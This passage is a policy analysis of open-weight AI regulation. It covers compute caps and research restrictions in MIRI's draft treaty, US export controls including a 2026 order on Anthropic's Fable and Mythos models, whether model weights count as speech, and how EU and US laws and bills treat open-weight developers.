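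Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 60 to the same source, so these estimates are rough.

### Whether progress depends on large training runs

The formula C = A × T assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. If the biggest gains appear only in very large runs, a cap would already block many of them, and there would be less reason to restrict papers.

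Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models, with at most 29 million parameters. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, and removed later improvements to see how much each had contributed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation, and their combined effect was only about a third of what their separate gains would predict if multiplied together. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

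Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. At that size, the total gain since 2012 was a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes that help more in bigger runs: the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a decade might be a factor of only about 20, which is less than the improvement in hardware. They conclude that limits on computation, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

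This is a long extrapolation from very small models, and it covers no methods later than 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found a similar effect to be negligible in historical data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves the effect out of its main estimate but acknowledges that it could exist. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the effect more credence and accepts that progress so far has mostly favoured large runs. Under its most extreme assumption, even a sudden leap in algorithms would bring little benefit until developers had enough computation to use the new algorithms.

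However, a method that helps at a large scale can still take little computation to invent. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computation used for each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight H100s. All the experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. MIRI's draft would require a report at 250 times that amount. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found gains of up to 3.5-fold in small models from methods that work at any scale, and concluded that limits on hardware can't prevent all progress.

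Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing of methods at scale. The computation used in these papers was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a cap like MIRI's would then begin to restrict research by itself. But Barnett assumed a limit on a researcher's total computation, while MIRI's cap applies to each run and so leaves more room for experiments.

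The results from Gundlach and colleagues also support a cap less than they first seem to. The 3,360-fold gain is for runs of about 10²² FLOP, well below the cap of 10²⁴, so a developer who obeyed the cap could have used all of it. The cap would block only methods whose benefits appear in runs above it, and there is no good evidence on how many of those remain. The results do give some reason to doubt that home computers will soon be able to train dangerous models, since very small runs have gained much less.

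### The case for leaving research open

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. That seems too strong if dangerous systems still need far more training compute than the cap allows. If they need a hundred times more, research would take over a year to close the gap even at the fastest estimated rate, and four years at the threefold rate. The gap could be much smaller, but nobody can currently measure it.

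A government could also leave research open and lower the cap as methods improve. At the threefold rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. Open developers could use the new methods too, so the best model they could lawfully train might stay about as good and become cheaper. But the agency would have to guess the right rate. If it lowered the cap by more than methods had improved for runs of that size, open models would get worse each year. It would also have to find and monitor smaller and smaller sets of chips, so leaving research open would require more surveillance of hardware.

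Open publication would help the agency with that guess. Barnett could estimate how much compute it took to develop innovations only because Meta, DeepSeek and many academics had described their methods in detail. He could not include the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Under Article VIII the agency would see controlled research, but outsiders might not, and they could not then check whether the agency had set a sensible cap.

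The restrictions would also harm safety research. Scher and colleagues hope to do negligible damage outside AI but accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Methods for making a model behave better often make it more useful as well. For example, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, to make models less harmful. Gundlach and colleagues list it among the methods that "enable" new capabilities. A regulator could reasonably make the same judgment and restrict the next method of this kind.

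Some proposals would not restrict papers. Barnett recommends that governments now track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, require companies to report capabilities, and pursue diplomacy. None of these measures would stop a researcher from publishing, even though Barnett counts new papers on decentralised training among the trends that could make a later halt impossible. Toh and Jain's limits apply to building, deploying and accessing AI systems, so they don't cover a paper about a method.

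The 2025 statement against superintelligence doesn't mention publication. This omission gives researchers little protection, because a government would have to decide what counts as development, and MIRI's attempt to put the statement into practice includes a research ban.

### What counts as advancing general capability

Both of MIRI's later papers leave open exactly which research a treaty should restrict, and the original draft is inconsistent. The text of Article VIII applies only to research with a "significant" gain in capability or a "dramatic" saving in computation, but the notes call for prohibiting all research that might make AI more efficient to train.

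Allen-Zhu's Canon layer, a one-line addition, saved about 30% of training tokens, which is equivalent to about four months of progress at the threefold rate. It is probably too modest to fall under the text of the article, but the notes clearly cover it. A rule that ignored every modest improvement would let them accumulate. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold, which could still equal about two years of progress.

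A regulator might instead require each project to declare a narrow task in advance. But the Transformer was first designed for machine translation, so its inventors could have honestly declared one. A regulator could also restrict any method that works well outside its original field. This would cover the Transformer but also a great deal of ordinary machine learning, and often nobody would know whether the restriction applied until other people had read the paper and tried the method. Any workable boundary would leave a lot to the judgment of the research division, whose members represent governments.

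### Four test cases

The following table applies the two versions of Article VIII, and a training cap with no research rules, to four hypothetical projects.

| Project | Scher and colleagues' draft | The book site's draft | Training cap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability paper using open weights | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| More efficient optimiser | Depends on the size of the gain | Restricted | Allowed |
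| Decentralised training method | Restricted if it would help someone avoid monitoring | Restricted | Allowed |
| Medical model | Encouraged, unless its methods are general | No research exemption | Allowed if the run is below the cap |

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. They can do much of this by running a model that is already public, which MIRI would allow. The book site's draft also invites countries to fund interpretability research. But a team might learn why one design works better than another and publish a paper that includes advice on making training cheaper. That advice might be restricted, even though the rest of the paper would be safety research. The work would also slowly become dated, because the most capable models available to study would be those from before the treaty.

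An optimiser is the procedure for updating a model's weights after each batch of training data. The experiments behind AdamW, a widely used optimiser, took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to Barnett, so a team could develop a successor without having to report a training run. Only the research ban would prevent this. The book site's draft names optimisers. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a 5% saving in training compute would probably be allowed and a tenfold saving would not, but the researchers wouldn't know which they had achieved until they had done the work.

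Decentralised training is the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep all research open. It could let universities and volunteers pool their chips to train an open model that none of them could train alone. It could also let someone carry out a banned run on many small clusters that inspectors never see. A cap without research rules would still allow papers on these methods and forbid only the oversized run, which the methods would make harder to detect. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. If governments restrict any AI papers, the case for restricting these is strongest, because they directly weaken enforcement of the cap. But companies and small groups have already published a good deal of this research, and a ban could only slow further improvements.

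Scher and colleagues want to protect projects such as a model that reads medical scans. Their exemption would cover the research, but the usual approval rules would still apply to the training run. The exemption would no longer clearly apply if the team invented a way to learn from far fewer examples, because that method might work just as well for a chatbot. A cap with no research rules would let the team publish the method but would forbid a training run above the limit, however narrow its purpose, unless the law included an exception like the one for medical technology in MIRI's draft. Toh and Jain's scheme would not restrict the method but might restrict who could download the model, because it considers how high the stakes are in the field where the model is used.

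## Rules on publishing weights and where they can be enforced

MIRI's draft treaty has no rule on publishing weights. Weights usually go from the developer to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and then to cloud companies, businesses and private computers. A government could apply a rule at any of these stages, but it gets harder to enforce as the number of copies grows.

### From the developer to the user

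| Kind of rule | Who has to obey it | What stays lawful | Where it fails once copies exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or test before publication | The developer | Training, in-house use, selling access | Refusing or revoking a licence recalls nothing |
| Export control | Anyone who sends the weights abroad or gives them to a foreigner | Giving them to Americans | A public download reaches every country at once |
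| Duties on hosting sites | Hugging Face and similar sites | Keeping and running a copy | People pass copies on through other sites |
| Duties on cloud providers | Companies that rent out chips | Running a model on one's own hardware | Small models don't need rented chips |
| Limits on government or business use | Public agencies and the firms covered | Private use and research | Criminals ignore them |
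| Liability for harm | Whoever the law makes responsible | Publishing, at the developer's own risk | The person at fault may be unknown, abroad or broke |

The great advantage of a licence is that it applies while one company still holds every copy. *Policy Approaches*, by NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, describes several versions. The government could prohibit wide distribution, or require a staged release in which the developer gives access to larger and larger groups as it learns about the risks. The United States has nothing this strict. According to *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, an essay on American AI controls, developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model for testing under an executive order of June 2026, but the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

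Staged release also depends on every early recipient keeping the weights private. Meta initially gave LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them on a file-sharing network.

Cloud providers could help enforce these rules mostly for the largest models. Few people own the four GB300 chips that Ergo needs, so many users would have to rent them, and a provider could refuse if it knew what they were running. A proposed American rule would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. It never took effect, and it wouldn't have covered people who only ran a published model. Smaller models can run without a cloud provider. One with 8 billion parameters takes up only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and an ordinary laptop can run it.

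Limits on use are easier to enforce because agencies and large companies keep records and fear losing contracts. These limits shrink the market for a model but don't prevent anyone from downloading it. Liability also leaves publication legal, but it could make developers more careful about what they publish. It is hard to decide who caused the harm when several groups have modified a model in turn. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says developers should reduce likely and foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Under that standard, a court would have to decide what counts as acceptable when a stranger can remove a model's safeguards for under $200.

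### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The United States has come closest to regulating weights directly through export control. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule on AI diffusion, the spread of advanced chips and models to other countries. The rule included new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models (Mince, 2025, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*). The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, a hundred times MIRI's cap.

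The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could export controlled weights to the third tier. In other countries outside the United States, only companies headquartered in the first tier could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

Published weights were exempt, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model. A company would have had to meet the security standards to keep a very large model's weights in its own data centre abroad, but it could have posted the same weights for anyone to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reason, which was that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

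The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* points out. This makes some sense, since there is little point in guarding a capability that anyone can download, but it meant that a new best open-weight model, including a Chinese one, would have freed every weaker American closed model from control.

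The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the diffusion rule and would not enforce it. That August, Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had suggested the government opposed export controls on open-weight models. But in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule therefore remained legally in effect. Even if that's right, the diffusion rule exempts open weights.

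### What the Commerce Department ordered in June 2026

Anthropic launched two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter threatening criminal and civil penalties. The letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license prior to the export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model, according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (News Times, 2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter.

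According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a licence to send a model out of the United States, move it between foreign countries or transfer it within one. It also needed a licence to release a model to a foreigner inside the United States, even an employee. Such a release is called a "deemed export" because export law treats it like sending the technology to that person's home country.

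Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered all access by foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, although the government had not asked for a worldwide shutdown.

Lutnick's letter gave no reason. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

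The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June he withdrew the 12 June controls on both Mythos and Fable, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved partners.

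### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls export controls on models and on access to them unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the law allows controls on access. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

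The government's best reply is probably that access to Fable's answers gives away some of the technology if a foreign company can train its own model on them, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules exclude ordinary software's object code (the version that computers run) from deemed exports, even though programmers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

Lutnick also relied on a power concerning military-intelligence uses in a few named countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible overall but doubts that remote use is an export. He notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. One company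 sued over the order on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

### Whether the order's reasoning would reach open weights

It is much easier to decide what counts as a release for open weights, because downloading a model transfers the model itself. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology.

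But section 734.7 of the export regulations exempts published software, so a model that anyone can download should fall outside the rules that Lutnick used. The order's reasoning therefore doesn't extend to weights that are already public, and even if it did, the developer couldn't comply for copies it doesn't control.

If a letter arrived the day before publication, the developer would find it harder to avoid the requirement. The weights would still be secret, so the department could require a licence to send them to a foreigner. The developer might argue that posting them for everyone is publication and needs no licence, which was the assumption behind the 2025 rule. But no court has tested that argument for weights, and a developer who relied on it would risk prosecution, so most companies would probably wait.

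The exemption may also depend on the terms of release. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024) reported that Microsoft read the rules to require a published model to be available "without limitation on distribution". A developer that approves each person before a download would struggle to meet that test. Ergo's status is less clear because of Amazon's acceptable use policy, but Amazon could reasonably argue that the policy limits what people do with the model, not who may have it.

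The department can also narrow the exemption, which already excludes files posted online that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. A similar exception for the weights of powerful models would give officials a clear basis for blocking publication, but this would raise the constitutional questions discussed below.

The government's worry about jailbreaks applies even more strongly to open models. Anthropic defended Fable partly by citing its monitoring and 30-day retention of customer data, which aren't possible with a downloaded copy. If a narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a closed model, it's hard to see how any open model with similar abilities could be allowed. But Anthropic's other argument would help open developers. Four members of the House asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models already had the capability that worried him (*Members of Congress' Letter to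 Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If they did, restricting one more model would achieve less.

An export licence would also be poorly suited to a model meant for everyone. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that developers would have to check who their customers were, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse by Americans. In practice, a developer could not publish weights for Americans only, because someone would soon repost them.

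### What export control can still do after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of published weights but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are a better chokepoint than weights, which cost almost nothing to copy. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips according to their performance, destination and end user. Someone in a restricted country can download Ergo in an afternoon but still needs hardware to run it, and far more hardware to serve thousands of users.

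Renting chips weakens this control, since a foreign customer can run the model in an American data centre without importing anything. A duty on cloud companies to screen customers could work, at least for large models, because the companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose. The duty would probably need a new law, for the same reason that the order on Fable was doubtful.

The government can also act against the developer. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Being listed could make it harder for a company to train its next model, but wouldn't affect the models it had already published.

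All these controls work better against large models than small ones, and better against a service with many customers than against one person who wants to misuse a model at home. The controls are therefore useful for slowing a foreign industry or military, but much less useful against an individual criminal.

### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a rule on publishing weights may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking before anyone has judged whether what they say is unlawful. A law requiring newspapers to get permission before printing an article would almost certainly be struck down, and if weights count as speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them might be too.

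The argument against treating weights as speech is that nobody reads them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law can restrict sending weights because of what they do, since they generally don't express anything. Another Lawfare article argues, by contrast, that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech". On that view, a government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test before restricting them, though the article concedes that the point is contestable.

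That last argument seems to prove too much. Developers train language models on people's writing and make many choices about how a model should talk, but the published file doesn't communicate those choices to anyone who opens it. A stronger argument for protection is that researchers study weights and use them to explain their findings, much as programmers use code.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States controlled encryption software as a weapon and later as a sensitive export. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without a licence, because source code can express ideas and officials had too much discretion to refuse licences. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no final decision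 on the question followed. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but didn't decide whether the licensing rules were lawful.

Other courts sided with the government. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial court rejected a free-speech challenge to export controls on a disk of encryption code, reasoning that the government wasn't trying to suppress the ideas in it. An appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

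Lawfare's claim that courts have "repeatedly upheld" such restrictions even for source code is therefore fair but leaves out *Bernstein*. The cases also suggest that a court could treat weights as speech, give them some protection, and still allow a narrow rule aimed at their function. The government would have a weaker case if it refused licences because it disliked a model's political output.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. When officials license speech, American courts have long required the law to set clear standards for refusing permission and a short deadline for deciding. The applicant must also be able to go to court quickly, and the government must justify a refusal.

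Lutnick's order had few of these features. It applied "until further notice" and included no explanation of the danger or what would remove it. The House members had to ask which criteria would end the restriction and who would decide. A licensing law with the usual safeguards would be slower for the government, but a developer would know what it had to prove or fix before publishing. Such a law would also be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech.

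### Why a paper has more protection

A paper is more clearly protected speech than a model is, because people write papers for other people to read. To stop publication, the government would have to show something close to an immediate threat to national security. A paper on a better optimiser would rarely meet that test, because its readers would still have to train a model before they could do harm. Publishing weights can lead to harm more directly, because the model is already trained.

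In *Karn*, the State Department let anyone export the book *Applied Cryptography* but required a licence to export a disk containing the same source code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP later took advantage of this difference by printing its source code as books, sending them to Europe and scanning them there.

Printing wouldn't work for weights, because an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 13 million pages at five characters per number and 3,000 characters per page.

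Training code falls between papers and weights. People can read and learn from it, so the reasoning in *Bernstein* applies more directly to code than to weights. But a complete training program also performs a function when someone runs it, so a court might treat it like the program in *Corley*. The formula for a Canon layer would be safe to publish in a paper and probably in a short piece of code.

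The constitutional protection is therefore strongest for papers, which MIRI's Article VIII would restrict, and weakest for weights, which the draft does not restrict. Signing a treaty wouldn't remove that protection, because American courts don't allow treaties to override the Constitution.

### What a ban would need

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on). The answers depend on which act the ban covers.

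A ban on publishing new models would be the easiest rule to enforce, because few organisations can train a strong model and most of them are well-known companies. The law would need a threshold, or it would also cover a student's tiny model. It would also need a rule for derivatives, since somebody could publish a much-improved version of an old model. Above all, it would need other countries to join. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. An article in Just Security argues that stopping open-weight development in the United States alone would probably not slow China but would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

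China might restrict its own releases. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke describes a surprise Chinese proposal for export controls and concludes that Beijing isn't stopping the outflow for now but is showing that it can. If both countries stopped releasing weights, few strong new open models would appear, and existing ones would stay available but slowly become outdated.

A ban on hosting would require sites to recognise prohibited models. Sites often find forbidden files by their hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. Fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights to make it smaller changes many of them. A site could instead compare the weights with those of known models, because a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to the original. It would have to check every upload this way, and couldn't check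 encrypted files.

A ban on possession or use would be the hardest to enforce. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have been downloaded more than a billion times, according to National Law Review. A copy of an 8-billion-parameter model fits on a memory stick, and police can't search every computer. Law-abiding companies, universities and hospitals would delete their copies, and the public would lose most of the benefits of open models. People who already planned to misuse the models would have little reason to delete theirs.

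A ban on publishing weights would affect sovereignty most in countries that don't train strong models of their own. National Law Review reports that at the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned about what would happen if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Open weights are these countries' main protection against that. Under a ban, they would have to use models hosted by foreign companies, as Fable's customers did before it disappeared overnight, or pay to train their own.

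## How laws and bills treat open-weight developers

Neither the European Union nor any American state bans open-weight models as such. The laws already passed put duties on the developers of very large models, and those duties are mostly the same whether a company publishes the weights or sells access. Some bills before Congress in December 2026 would let officials stop a release.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers the most models. In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed SB 315. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's written plan for finding and reducing the most serious risks from its models.

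Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June 2026 and then split it into separate bills. The safety rules are in the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it, so far without Obernolte's support. Two stronger proposals followed in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

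None of these bills is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the bills would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

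### Which models the rules cover

The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP of training as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", which brings some basic duties. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings much heavier duties. The American thresholds in SB 53, the RAISE Act and July's FRONTIER Act are all 10²⁶ FLOP (for the FRONTIER Act, see Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

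The difference between the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds matters a lot for open developers. Mistral's Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens of training and 10²⁶ after about 340 trillion. A large company could plausibly train on 34 trillion tokens, but 340 trillion is nearly twenty times as much text as Marin planned to use. Marin's run, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below both thresholds, as does the 70-billion-parameter model that MIRI's treaty would ban.

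The laws and proposals also differ in which computation they count. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the MIRI draft appears to leave out. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer, but doesn't mention data generation.

Company size matters too. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The July FRONTIER Act has three classes, based on totals over the previous 36 months:

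| Class | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also submit to continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

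A developer moves up a class only if it meets both financial tests. A non-profit with little revenue could therefore use $2 billion worth of donated computing to build an open model and stay in the lowest class. The tests measure a developer's resources, which are only an indirect sign of how dangerous its published work is.

The bill lets officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model with the same abilities as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the bill would not cover it. This helps open developers, who tend to reach a capability later and with less computation than the leading companies, but it is a serious weakness if the capability was the reason for the rule.

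### Whether open weights are exempt

Only the EU has a real exemption, and it is narrow. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements if they also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it.

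Developers don't have to publish the training data, so this definition is much closer to "open weights" than to the Open Source Initiative's standard. The Commission's guidelines also exclude licences that forbid commercial use, limit the model to research or require payment, though they accept some restrictions aimed at safety. Whether Ergo qualifies would depend on how the Commission reads Amazon's acceptable use policy.

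The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. A company that publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has the same obligations as a closed developer. The exemption therefore mostly helps developers whose models weren't lawmakers' main concern.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and neither do the FRONTIER Act's definitions and reporting duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to someone else for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers a public download. The bill does make some allowance for openness. A large developer's framework has to explain how it protects "nonpublic model weights", so a company wouldn't have to guard weights it has already published.

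The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has a similar exemption. Its security commitment stops applying once a model's weights are public, and it doesn't cover models less capable than one people can already download. For the same reason, the 2025 American rule on AI diffusion exempted weaker closed models from export control.

The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting rule also fits open weights badly. The Act defines a "critical safety incident" to include any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, and a developer would have 72 hours to report one. (SB 53 counts such a modification only if it leads to death or injury.) If a licence forbids removing the model's safeguards, and a user removes them and posts the result, the developer might have to report the modification as unauthorised, along with hundreds of others like it. A developer could avoid this, without making anyone safer,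 by allowing every modification in its licence.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also weakens a common defence of open release, which is that the information is already available. The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't rely on the exclusion by showing that another company's open model already gives the same dangerous answer. Lawmakers probably wanted to stop each company from justifying its release by citing an earlier one. But if anyone with a laptop can already get the information, one more model that provides it may add very little harm.

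### What has to happen before publication

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will, so notice can be due well before training ends. Recital 112 says early notice is especially important for models that the developer plans to release openly, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. The developer must also evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to wait for permission.

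The July FRONTIER Act requires a public report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The report describes the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework. A smaller developer without a framework would have no such assessment to describe, so its report could contain little information.

Publishing the weights of a model previously available only through an API can count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new report. This is a sensible provision, but a developer could publish the report and the weights at the same time. If outsiders then found a serious problem in the report, it would be too late to withdraw the weights. The same deadline gives the public much less protection against a mistake in an open release than in a closed one.

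*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". Even its audits are partly about visibility, since the annual auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Only the very large developers have to hire an organisation to judge adequacy, based on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could count the benefits of open weights, such as independent safety research, but would also have to count the risk that somebody removes the safeguards.

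Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would instead work inside AI companies and test models against government standards before internal or external deployment.

Requiring approval before release suits open weights better than requiring a report on the day of release, but the approval would have to specify the form of release. A regulator might reasonably let a developer offer a model through an API but not publish its weights. If one approval covered both, a developer could get it for API access, which is safer, and then use it to publish the weights.

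Licensing would also favour large companies. Amazon can pay for months of testing before it releases a model, but a university group may lose its researchers and its computing grant during the wait. Government evaluators can also work more easily in a company's office than with a project whose contributors live in ten countries. These burdens are easier to justify for a model near the frontier than for a small open model, so the threshold for requiring a licence matters a lot.

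### Who can block a release, and what recall means

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to fix a violation, reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

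A company can withdraw a model offered through an API by no longer serving European customers. For an open model, the Commission could ask the developer to delete its download page and stop releasing new versions. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Nobody can do that to copies on other people's computers, and the developer can't identify the people who have them. The Commission could at most punish a developer for failing to take the steps it still can, such as deleting the download page.

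Other European rules could still reduce the use of a withdrawn model. Businesses that put it into medical devices or hiring software have their own duties, and most would probably replace it, but a private person who runs it at home would have little reason to notice the withdrawal.

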